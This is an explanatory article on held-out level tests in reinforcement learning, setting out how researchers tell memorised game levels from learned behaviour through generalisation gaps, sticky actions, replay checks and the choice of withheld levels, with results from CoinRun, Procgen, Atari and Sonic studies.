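# Held-out levels in reinforcement learning: telling memorisation from learned behaviour

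## What a held-out level test asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Researchers often use video games because games keep score automatically and an emulator can run an old game at a hundred times its original speed.

Suppose an agent trains on ten levels of a platform game until it finishes nearly every attempt. It may have learned to play, jumping when a pit comes up and waiting when an enemy blocks the way, or it may have memorised which button to press at each moment of those ten levels. Its score on them would be the same either way. In a held-out level test, the researcher keeps one or more levels out of training, then scores the finished agent on them with no further learning. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) reported in *Quantifying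 Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents often fail catastrophically on new levels.

### The agent and its levels

At each step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is the picture on the screen. In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built for this kind of test, the picture is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The agent's policy, its rule for acting, turns those numbers into a probability for each available action. The agent acts, the game advances one step, and a new picture arrives. An episode is one attempt at a level. In CoinRun, it ends when the character takes the coin at the far right, dies, or uses up 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward from one episode, and CoinRun's only reward is a fixed amount for the coin.

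A level is one playable instance of a game, with its own layout. Human designers laid out the levels of Super Mario Bros. and Sonic the Hedgehog, so the supply is small. Other games have a level generator, a program that builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level. CoinRun's generator picks a difficulty from one to three, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so a researcher can hold out as many levels as necessary for the test by setting some seeds aside.

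The policy is usually a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small pattern detectors across an image so it can respond to the same shape anywhere. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on seven Atari games using only raw pixels as input. Most agents in the literature on held-out levels learn by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and adjusting it to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It clips the adjustment to remove the incentive for large changes.

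PPO optimises only the reward that the agent collects on its training levels. A policy that reacts to a pit can earn exactly the same reward there as one that recognises the level and recalls where the pit is. The objective then favours neither, so training may well keep whichever policy the network finds first.

### One policy for a family of levels

A single game is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which, a rule for the reward, and a distribution over starting states. This is enough to describe one level. For a collection of levels, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context. The context fixes everything about the level except the list of available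 actions, and it can change only between episodes. The context is the seed in a game with a level generator, and would be the stage in Super Mario Bros.

The researcher picks a training set and a test set of contexts from the whole family, and uses a single policy for both. A CoinRun agent sees the screen but not the level's seed, so if its behaviour depends on which level it is in, it has to recognise the level from the screen. The agent can play the training levels for a fixed number of steps, and the aim is the highest expected return on the test levels.

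The definition doesn't specify how much the levels must have in common, and Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct families of levels in which generalising is impossible. For example, red doors in a game might be safe on every training level and deadly on every held-out one, with nothing on the screen to indicate the change. An agent could pass that test only by luck, however well it had learned the training levels. Anyone who runs a held-out level test is therefore assuming that the training levels contain what the held-out levels require.

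This setup is still in use. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings, describes a context that stays fixed during an episode and a test in a context the agent has not met.

### The generalisation gap

The commonest summary of the test is the generalisation gap, the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels. In symbols, with π for the policy and R(π, L) for its expected return averaged over a set of levels L:

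Gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, held-out levels)

In an invented example, a coin is worth 10 points. An agent takes the coin in 90 per cent of its episodes on 200 training levels, for a mean return of 9. On 100 held-out levels it takes the coin in 60 per cent, for a mean return of 6. The gap is 9 − 6 = 3. If the two sets are equally hard, then about 3 of the agent's 9 points depended on training on those particular levels.

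An agent that presses buttons at random might reach the coin 30 per cent of the time on both the training and held-out levels. Its gap would be 3 − 3 = 0, which looks perfect. Kirk and colleagues give this as a reason never to use the gap alone. Easy held-out levels also shrink the gap, whatever the agent has learned. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at the return on the test levels and using the gap as a supplement, either to break ties or when a user cares more about a score that holds up outside training than about a high one.

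Researchers have not always followed that advice. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, calls the gap the field's headline measure of transfer and objects that papers almost always report it without a reference point. Keshari proposes the random floor, which is the return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, measured on the same levels in the same way. In the invented example the floor is 3, so the trained agent's 6 on held-out levels is only 3 points better than chance.

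### Testing without further learning

In a zero-shot test, the agent plays the held-out levels without further training on them. Cobbe and colleagues test their CoinRun agents this way. The alternative is to let the agent keep learning on the test level (fine-tuning) and count its returns as it improves.

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a fine-tuning benchmark from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. Designers may use the training levels as much or as little as they like. The agent then gets a million steps on each test level, and its score is the average return over all the episodes in those steps.

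Nichol and colleagues' baselines show how hard such a score is to interpret. One, JERK, is a script that takes no input from the screen. It runs right, jumps now and then, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays its most rewarding button sequences more and more often. JERK scored 1,904 without using the training levels. PPO scored 1,489 when it started from nothing on each test level, and 3,128 with prior training on all the training levels. The gap between the two PPO scores is good evidence that something useful carried over. The 3,128 alone would not show this, because it combines what the agent learned beforehand with what it learned during a million steps on the test level. JERK shows that what an agent learns there can be a memorised route, and Nichol and colleagues concede that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorisation.

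How well an agent plays a new level at first is also separate in practice from how well it then learns that level. In the same experiments, the zero-shot score, measured before any training on the test levels, rose little after the first few million steps of joint training, while results after training on the test levels kept improving until roughly 50 million steps of joint training. Fine-tuning is therefore the way to test how quickly an agent picks up a new level. The zero-shot score is the direct evidence of whether it memorised its old levels, because the agent has had no chance to learn the new one by heart.

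For zero-shot tests, Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory, which can adjust to what it has seen earlier in the same episode. They rule out learning that carries over from one test episode to the next.

### New levels and new games

A held-out level belongs to a game the agent has already played, with the same controls and rules. It can also closely resemble the training levels, as in the Sonic benchmark. Each Sonic game is divided into zones, and each zone into levels called acts. Acts in the same zone tend to share textures and objects. Nichol and colleagues chose zones with more than one act and held out one act from each, so the agent meets mostly familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement.

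A new game demands much more of an agent than a new level does, because the rules change and the same button may do something else. If an agent trained on Space Invaders fails at Pac-Man, that doesn't show whether it memorised Space Invaders. Formally, each game in Procgen, a suite of games with level generators, is a separate family of contexts, and the researcher trains and tests a policy within one family.

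Atari researchers held out whole games rather than levels. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released the software that made Atari games a standard testbed, and warned that training and evaluating on the same data can grossly overestimate performance. They therefore tuned their methods on five games and evaluated them on fifty others. On each of the fifty, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. This split guarded against methods that suited only the five tuning games, but it could not reveal whether an agent had memorised the game it had trained on.

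That procedure is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm can learn a game at all, and it spread. The original software also started each game in the same state, with no randomness afterwards. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) noted that an agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions. They also found that later researchers had applied even the split between games inconsistently. Schulman and colleagues followed the same custom when they introduced PPO, comparing algorithms on Atari by their average reward during training, either over the whole run or over its last 100 episodes.

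By 2018 it was a common complaint that reinforcement learning agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Nichol and colleagues wrote that the field tends to "train on the test set". *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's public announcement of CoinRun, also compares the field with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), where a separate test set had long been standard. Kirk and colleagues later argued that testing on held-out seeds should be the default in all of reinforcement learning, including work that isn't specifically about generalisation.

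### From memorisation to learned behaviour

Memorisation here means success on a level that depends on having trained on that level. Learned behaviour responds to what is on the screen and works on levels the agent never trained on. The two are better treated as ends of a scale than as the alternatives presented in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025), which kept stage 3-3 of Super Mario Bros. out of training. One agent can show both, jumping any pit it meets but taking the upper path on level seven only because that path earned reward there. The policies in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) that trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game look close to the memorising end, because they scored near the maximum on that level and often below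 random play on others.

An agent's score on its training levels cannot tell us how far it has memorised them rather than learned behaviour that carries over to new levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small mazes, where the agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. The best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. At every training set size, the best agents reached this optimum on their training mazes. On new mazes, returns varied widely and rose with the number of training mazes, and agents trained on only 10 did badly throughout.

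To make general skill useless, they then randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, keeping the flips fixed for each maze. At a flipping probability of one half, an object's appearance gives no clue about whether to collect it, so an agent can do well only by knowing the maze. With small training sets, agents still came close to the optimum in training. An agent can therefore get a near-perfect training score even when there is nothing to learn except the levels themselves.

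Scores on training and held-out levels can move in opposite directions. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes, using one seed and therefore one arrangement of the boxes. Early in training, the arm learned a simple throw that did slightly better on new arrangements. With more training, it overfitted to that one arrangement, and its return on new ones fell.

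## How an agent can memorise a level

Memorising a level can mean different things, from replaying a list of button presses to recognising the colour of a background. The difference matters because a check that detects one can miss another completely. Some checks also work on the training levels, so they can be used even when no level can be spared for a held-out test.

### A fixed sequence of actions

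The simplest way for an agent to memorise a level is to press the same buttons at the same moments in every attempt, regardless of what is on the screen. This works as long as the game responds identically every time.

Most Atari games play out the same way each time a computer player presses the same buttons on the same frames. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, so some programmers used a formula that produced a new number on every frame, including the frames of the title screen. A human takes an unpredictable time to press start, and that delay randomised the game. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that a computer player supplies no such delay, so the game is not randomised.

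Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that deliberately exploits a game's determinism. It stores a tree of every history of actions and screens it has encountered. It only needs to try an action once after a given history to know exactly what follows, because the game will always respond the same way. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the most rewarding path so far, then replays that path, occasionally taking a random action in case it leads to something better. The screens in the tree add no information, since the actions already determine them.

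After 50 million frames of play, the Brute beat DQN on two of five games. DQN is a deep learning method descended from the 2013 Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues' remedy is sticky actions. At every step there is a fixed probability, 0.25 in their experiments, that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game, while an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. The average scores, with and without sticky actions, were:

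| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, sticky | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute kept 38 per cent of its score in Beam Rider and less than 15 per cent in the other games. DQN kept at least 89 per cent of its score in every game.

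Hausknecht and Stone compared several ways of disrupting agents that memorise action sequences. They tested two kinds of agent, both produced by simulated evolution. One had evolved on fully deterministic games and was known to memorise. The other had evolved with random actions on 0.5 per cent of frames. A good disruption should ruin the memoriser's score without affecting the other agent's. Across 61 games, replacing just 0.5 per cent of actions with random ones was enough to ruin the memoriser's score. Repeating the last action worked just as well and harmed the other agent's score the least.

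A random delay of up to 499 frames before play gave a less clear result. The delay changed the memoriser's score in every game except Pitfall, where the score was zero either way, but it also hurt the agent that was used to randomness. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic once play begins, so methods like the Brute can still do well, presumably by storing a route for each starting point. They also note that the effect of the delay varies by game.

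Sticky actions became the usual choice. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, switched them on by default, and *ARROW* (2026) still follows the same protocol for its Atari experiments. As Hausknecht and Stone mention in a footnote about repeated actions, a policy that only ever presses one button is unaffected, so an agent that finishes an easy level by holding "right" would pass. The larger problem is that sticky actions test only whether an agent depends on exact timing, and most trained agents can memorise a level without depending on it.

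### A lookup from familiar screens

A neural network policy can memorise a level even though it responds to the screen, by learning which action goes with each screen it has often seen there. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. It is soft because a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar images, so after a small slip the agent can use what it learned for a similar screen.

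The simplest maze was an empty 9 by 9 room, and the harder ones were 13 by 13, with scattered blocks or walls that formed tunnels. Two objects were worth +1, two were worth −1, and taking a key worth 0.1 ended the episode. An agent that hadn't taken the key after 200 steps lost a point.

The random-reward test gives some idea of how much a network can memorise, because it flips the signs of rewards at random so that an object's appearance doesn't predict its reward. With a flipping probability of one half, convolutional networks trained on 10 or 100 empty rooms scored the maximum of 2.1 in those rooms. Networks trained on 1,000 rooms scored 2.0, and those trained on 10,000 scored 1.2. (Each score is an average over the best three agents in that setting.) All of them scored below zero on held-out rooms. These networks could therefore memorise the rewards of about a thousand rooms almost perfectly,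 and a fair part of those in ten thousand.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that larger networks can generalise better even though they memorise more. Their larger convolutional networks memorised more than the smaller ones, scoring 1.6 on the 10,000 random rooms. After training on 100 rooms with normal rewards, the larger networks also scored slightly higher on held-out rooms, at 1.4 against 1.2. Networks without the convolutional structure, which have to learn separately what an object means in each position, scored only 0.9. What a network can easily represent seems to matter more here than how much it can store. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar finding about agents with memory. PPO with a standard recurrent network learned a strategy that carried over to changed corridor tasks, while an agent with a memory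 module called SHM coped only with settings inside the range it had trained on.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the usual Atari precautions, sticky actions and random starting positions, would have exposed the memorisation. They trained agents without either, then scored them again on the same rooms with one or both added. Agents that did badly on held-out rooms kept high scores in every case. Adding the disturbances during training didn't prevent memorisation either, as agents could still fit the random rewards in the empty rooms almost perfectly.

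A few recorded episodes, which Zhang and colleagues chose as illustrations, help explain why. One agent, trained on just 10 tunnel mazes, never left its starting corner on an unseen maze. On a training maze with sticky actions, it went up when it had chosen right, stepped back down, tried again and still finished with nearly the full reward. It had probably visited those neighbouring squares during training, because its policy samples actions at random and so wanders a little. Even a stickiness of 0.99 didn't stop it. Under the usual definition, when an action sticks, the emulator executes the action that the agent chose one step earlier, which in a maze is usually still reasonable.

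Another version of stickiness repeats whatever action the emulator last executed. At a stickiness of 0.99, this leaves the agent standing still for nearly the whole episode, so every agent fails, including those that generalise well. Neither version distinguished agents trained on 10 rooms from agents trained on 10,000.

Random starts are a harsher test. When the same tunnel agent began in a different part of a maze it had mastered, it spent all 200 steps stuck in a corner and ended on −1.34. But random starts can miss memorised rewards, because they test only navigation. Another agent had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, so it could know which objects to collect only by memorising them. Placed at a new starting point in a training maze, it walked to the right objects without trouble, because it had learned to navigate in general and had memorised the rewards in each maze.

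### The same levels in the same order

A long run of success can come from memorisation, just as a high score on a fixed set of levels can. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the 16 Procgen games.

In one experiment, every training episode began on the same first level. Agents that completed a level moved on to the next, always in the same order, and one failure ended the episode. This roughly imitates training on Atari, where each game begins in the same place and agents must survive the earlier parts to reach the later ones. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any of the games, even on the easy difficulty setting.

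In most of the games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores would have improved steadily. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the same agents on randomly chosen sequences of levels. The agents did very poorly, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that they had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

It isn't clear whether the agents memorised a fixed sequence of actions or which action to take on each screen. A fixed sequence could have worked in principle, because Procgen games are deterministic. But Cobbe and colleagues' networks normally see only one frame at a time, so they can't count steps, and the agents more likely memorised actions for each screen. The random sequences also seem to have drawn on all the available levels, so the test doesn't show how the agents would have done on the familiar levels in a new order.

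An agent may meet little variety even in a very long training run. An agent that keeps dying on the sixth level has seen only six levels, and it has practised the first far more than the rest. The same concern applies to current work on Atari. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that Atari-100K, a benchmark for learning from little experience, uses identical layouts for training and evaluation.

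### Incidental details on the screen

An agent can also depend on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with playing well. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example uses 47 training levels and 11 test levels from Sonic the Hedgehog.

They made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures, all of which change as Sonic moves through the level and so indicate how far he has got. The timer is especially useful for memorisation. If the level always unfolds in the same way, the agent can learn a fixed sequence of actions and use the timer to tell when to take each one.

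Song and colleagues then ran two training experiments. In the first, an agent that saw only the scoreboard reached a training reward of 5,000, the target set for agents that saw the whole screen. In the second, they trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are modest but larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 40. Either the scoreboard was a small part of the problem or the agents used the clouds instead.

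They also give a simple mathematical model. Let s be the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the enemies. The agent sees

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where f shows the state in the same way on every level, g_θ shows it in a way peculiar to level θ, and h combines the two into one picture. A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same on every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

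Training gives the agent no particular reason to ignore it. Suppose the correct action is P·s for some matrix P, and the agent can work out s from either part of the picture. On a single training level it can rely on f for a share α of its decision and on g_θ for the rest:

action = α·P·s + (1 − α)·P·s = P·s

Every value of α gives the correct action and the same reward. On a new level g_θ changes, and the second term's output is wrong. For a one-step version of this problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the dependence on g_θ, so a gap must appear. In their simulations the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many inputs would about double it. Adding layers to the network made the gap smaller, even though the extra layers did not let these linear policies represent any new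 functions.

One check is to cover part of the screen and measure how the score changes. Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, which shows whether agents do better without it. Covering it after training takes less compute and tests whether that particular agent depends on it. But the result can mislead. The score may fall only because the network has never seen a black rectangle before, or it may hold up because the background carries the same information.

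Saliency maps aren't a safe substitute. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, discuss PPO agents trained on Pong that estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which is programmed to follow the ball. The agents' saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so their play looks sensible. Blüml and colleagues argue that the only way to expose such a habit is to change the game, for instance by freezing the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent.

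They made more than 200 changes of this sort to Atari games by editing the console's memory during play. Most of the changes make the game easier for a person, or at least no harder, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway or shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. The agents had trained with sticky actions at the standard probability of 0.25, but every algorithm tested still lost a significant part of its performance across a set of these changes covering 17 games. Only IMPALA remained above human level on average. These results are good evidence that sticky actions don't prevent brittle policies. Not all of them are evidence of memorisation in the sense used here, since following the opponent's paddle would work in any normal game of Pong.

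### A value estimate that encodes the level's length

A less visible kind of memorisation occurs in the way PPO and similar algorithms learn. Alongside the policy, they train a value estimate, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current screen onwards, with future rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. The algorithm uses this prediction to determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

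Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an accurate value estimate may require knowing the level. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game that pays 10 points for reaching the goal. The opening screens are equivalent apart from their colours, and in both the agent should move right. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 the other. With an illustrative discount of 1 per cent per step, the opening screen is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.86 points in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05 in the long one.

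The layout of the opening screen doesn't show which level is longer, but the short level has a black background and the long one has a blue background. The network can therefore reduce the error in its value estimate by learning to predict a higher value for black backgrounds than for blue ones. If the policy and the value estimate share most of their network, as they usually do, the policy then depends on features the network learned in order to tell training levels apart.

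To look for this, Raileanu and Fergus plotted the value estimate over the course of a Ninja level. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose almost in a straight line, as though it tracked the number of steps left. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. They also trained PPO agents on six sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels had less accurate value estimates and did better on new levels. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the number of levels could easily cause both.

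Raileanu and Fergus found better evidence by changing the algorithm. They gave the value estimate its own network and trained the policy network to predict only how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, a quantity that depends less on the level's length than the value does. On a scale where PPO scores 100, the new method scored 131 on training levels and 162 on test levels, averaged over all 16 Procgen games. Agents generalised less well when they kept the extra prediction but used a single shared network, so separating the networks seems to help.

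The separate value network still encoded the level's length, and its estimates followed the same nearly straight line, even though the policy did well on new levels. So a value estimate that tracks the remaining steps is a reason to test the agent further, but it doesn't prove that the agent's behaviour is memorised.

### Checking without a held-out level

Replay is the most direct check for a fixed action sequence. The researcher records the actions from a successful episode and plays them back without letting the agent choose any. In a fully deterministic level, the replay always succeeds, regardless of how the agent originally chose its actions. Replay on an unchanged level therefore tests whether the level can be beaten without observations, not whether the agent memorised it.

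Replaying a fixed sequence of actions is a more useful test once something varies between attempts. *RESET* (2026), on robots that learn skills from a single demonstration, uses replay of the demonstration as a baseline and reports an average success rate of 8 per cent. A stored trajectory therefore isn't enough for those layouts. An agent could still succeed by memorising which action to take on each screen, which a blind replay cannot imitate.

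A replay can also fail because of the simulator. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, replayed 4,112 successful demonstrations from their exact starting states, and only 78 per cent succeeded again. The rate was 98 per cent for opening and closing things but 38 per cent for scooping up a tomato. Small differences appeared soon after the start and mattered most where the hand stayed in contact with an object. Conversely, a replay can score about as well as the live policy without reproducing its behaviour. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), which trained policies on a physical system to raise or lower drag, a blind replay achieved similar average drag to the live policy but did not reproduce how the drag varied over time.

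Researchers have also altered starting positions to test robot models that learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular benchmark whose test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where objects start. Leading models succeed on it more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the objects further, two of the three models reached for the place where the object used to be, and their success rates fell to zero. The third, pi0.5, still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks.

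The researchers then removed the target object, and the model closed its gripper on empty air at the usual spot. When they replaced the written instruction with gibberish, the model's movements barely changed. Its continued success in this last test is a warning sign that a researcher looking only for falling scores would have missed. The warning may be mild, because a model that has seen only one task in a given scene doesn't need the instruction.

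All these checks infer what an agent has stored from how it behaves, but some agents' memories can be inspected directly. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) studies a robot agent, SimplEvo, that stores its memories outside the network, including positions from earlier episodes. On unseen layouts, in the median successful episode, only 11 per cent of the points it moved through came within a centimetre of any stored position, so it was evidently not retracing old routes. The same comparison can't be made for a policy trained by PPO, because whatever it has memorised is spread through the weights of its network.

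## Choosing which levels to hold out

A badly chosen held-out level can make the result meaningless. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, tested agents on five levels of Missile Command, numbered 0 to 4. The player has to shoot down missiles before they destroy the cities below. Level 4 has more cities than missiles, so the player always wins. Agents trained on levels 0 and 1 with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO, won 34 per cent of their games across the three held-out levels, 2 to 4, but 1 per cent on levels 2 and 3 alone.

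### What to keep and what to change

A held-out level meant to separate memorisation from learned behaviour should have a new layout but the same controls, rules, enemies and artwork as the training levels. An agent that learned to deal with pits and enemies can then use those skills in the new level, where memorising the old layouts is not enough. If the level also introduces a new enemy, an agent might fail either because it memorised the training layouts or because it never learned to deal with that enemy.

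Training agents on different sets of Missile Command levels can help show whether they fail because of unfamiliar content or memorisation. Levels 0 and 1 contain only red missiles, and later levels add faster blue ones, so agents trained on levels 0 and 1 might have failed on levels 2 and 3 because of the blue missiles. But Balla and colleagues also trained agents on levels 0 and 2, which include both colours. Those agents won none of their games on level 1, where every missile is red, so unfamiliar missiles can't explain their failure. The game is also fully deterministic, and Balla and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a trajectory.

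It matters most that held-out levels use the same controls as the training levels, because an agent can't be expected to know what a button does in a level where its function has changed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained a model that handles images and text to play Super Mario Land. They left out two of the game's twelve levels because the controls work differently there, then trained on five of the other ten and tested on the remaining five.

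Artwork may matter too. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros., then continued training them on another level. The agents received no game reward, only a reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict. Earlier training helped more on level 1-2, which by their description has the same daytime colours as 1-1, than on level 1-3, which has night colours. Burda and colleagues attribute the difference to the colours, but the layouts also differed and the experiment covered only two pairs of levels, so this is weak evidence. New colours are a good way to check whether an agent depends on the scenery, but that is better done as a separate test.

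### One policy must suit every level

Some sets of levels reward memorisation no matter how the researcher splits them. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a condition that excludes such sets: there should be a single policy that is optimal on every training and test level. In symbols, there must be a policy π* such that

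R(π*, L) ≥ R(π, L) for every single level L and every policy π

where each policy can use only what the agent observes. Image classification gets this for free, since a picture's correct label is the same whether the picture is in the training set or the test set.

Irpan and Song's example of a violation is a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. If gravity differs between levels, the best movement does too. But gravity can't be inferred from a single observation, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation can't be optimal on all the levels.

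An invented platform game shows why this rewards memorising. Half of its levels have normal gravity and half have weak gravity, with nothing on the screen to show which. Each level has one pit, followed by a coin worth 10 points. A long jump clears the pit under normal gravity but lands on spikes under weak gravity. A short jump works only under weak gravity. A policy that treats every pit alike scores 5 points per level on average. A policy that identifies each training level by its scenery and repeats the jump that worked there scores 10. On held-out levels with the same mix, no policy's expected score can exceed 5.

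The training objective is neutral in an ordinary game, but here it favours memorising by 10 points to 5. Any algorithm that fits its training levels well will then show a gap of 5, whether or not it would memorise a normal game. Zhang and colleagues deliberately designed their random-reward mazes this way.

Irpan's remedy, in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On* (2019), is to make any change in the dynamics observable to the policy. The researcher can add the strength of gravity to the observation, or give the policy a memory so that it can work out gravity from its last jump. In the invented game, memory would help only if the agent could make a safe jump before the pit. Whether a set of levels satisfies the principle therefore depends on what the agent can observe and remember as well as on the levels.

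The principle guarantees that a good policy exists, but not that an agent can learn it from the training levels. In Super Mario Bros., the character moves differently underwater, but the water is visible, so a single policy could handle both land and water. An underwater stage would still be a poor held-out level for an agent trained only on land, because the agent has had no chance to learn to swim.

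### Levels of the same kind, or harder and stranger ones

If a researcher holds out a random selection from a set of similar levels, the test measures how much the agent depends on the particular levels it trained on. Irpan and Song call this out-of-sample error. If the researcher instead holds out harder levels, or levels by another designer, the result also includes out-of-distribution error, which comes from the difference between the two kinds of level. An agent may fail such a test even if it has learned behaviour that works on any level of the kind it trained on.

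In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and colleagues trained agents to play Frogs, a version of Frogger, on generated levels that grew harder as the agents improved. The agents won 57 per cent of new levels from the same generator at its hardest setting, but none of their games on the five levels designed by people. These results show that the agents had not simply memorised their training levels, but that what they had learned was still narrow.

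To look for the reason, Justesen and colleagues placed 1,000 generated levels and the five human-made ones on a two-dimensional map, with similar layouts close together. Human-made level 4 was the furthest outlier. It has a river along the player's starting row, a feature the generator never produces. But the agents also failed the other four human-made levels, which lay near a cluster of generated ones, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why. Researchers can use a map like this to spot an unusual held-out level, but not to establish that a level is a fair test.

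Blüml and colleagues argue that a lower score on a harder version of a game doesn't show that the agent learned the wrong thing, because even an agent that learned the right thing might score lower. They therefore mostly avoided changes that make a game harder. To check whether their changes did so, they recruited 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. A researcher without volunteers can instead train a separate agent directly on the candidate level. If that agent can't learn the level either, the level is no use for detecting memorisation.

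### One withheld level

The simplest design is to hold out one level and train on the rest. This takes a single training run and tests the agent that the researcher intends to use.

Justesen and colleagues' experiments on a Zelda-like game include a test of this kind. The player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed. They trained A2C agents on one or four of the game's five human-made levels. (They trained on human-made levels only in this game, because of limited computing power.) Each score for a trained agent averages 120 episodes from four training runs:

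| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 6.97 (trained) | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 (trained) |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 (trained) | 7.17 (trained) | 7.20 (trained) | 8.17 (trained) | 1.91 |
| Random play | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Agents trained on a single level did worse than random play in five of the eight tests on other human-made levels. Training on four levels raised the score on the withheld level 4 to 1.91. Justesen and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and 1.91 is far below the 5.93 scored by agents trained on level 4. But it is also well above random play, so the agents trained on four levels seem to have learned something that carries over to a level they hadn't seen.

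With this design, the conclusion can depend on which level the researcher withholds. Balla and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on level 0 of Aliens, a relative of Space Invaders. One used standard A2C, and the other, called GAP, averaged each pattern detector's response over the whole screen. GAP won 65 per cent of its games on level 3, where A2C won none, but A2C won 25 per cent on level 4, where GAP won none. A researcher who withheld only one of those levels would have confidently picked a winner, but would have picked the other agent if they had withheld the other level. The researcher should at least choose the level before seeing any results.

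### Every level withheld in turn

Rotation removes that choice. With K levels, the researcher trains K agents, each on all the levels but one, and tests each agent on the level it missed. If π₋ₖ is the agent that missed level k, the overall score is

(1/K) × [R(π₋₁, 1) + R(π₋₂, 2) + … + R(π₋K, K)]

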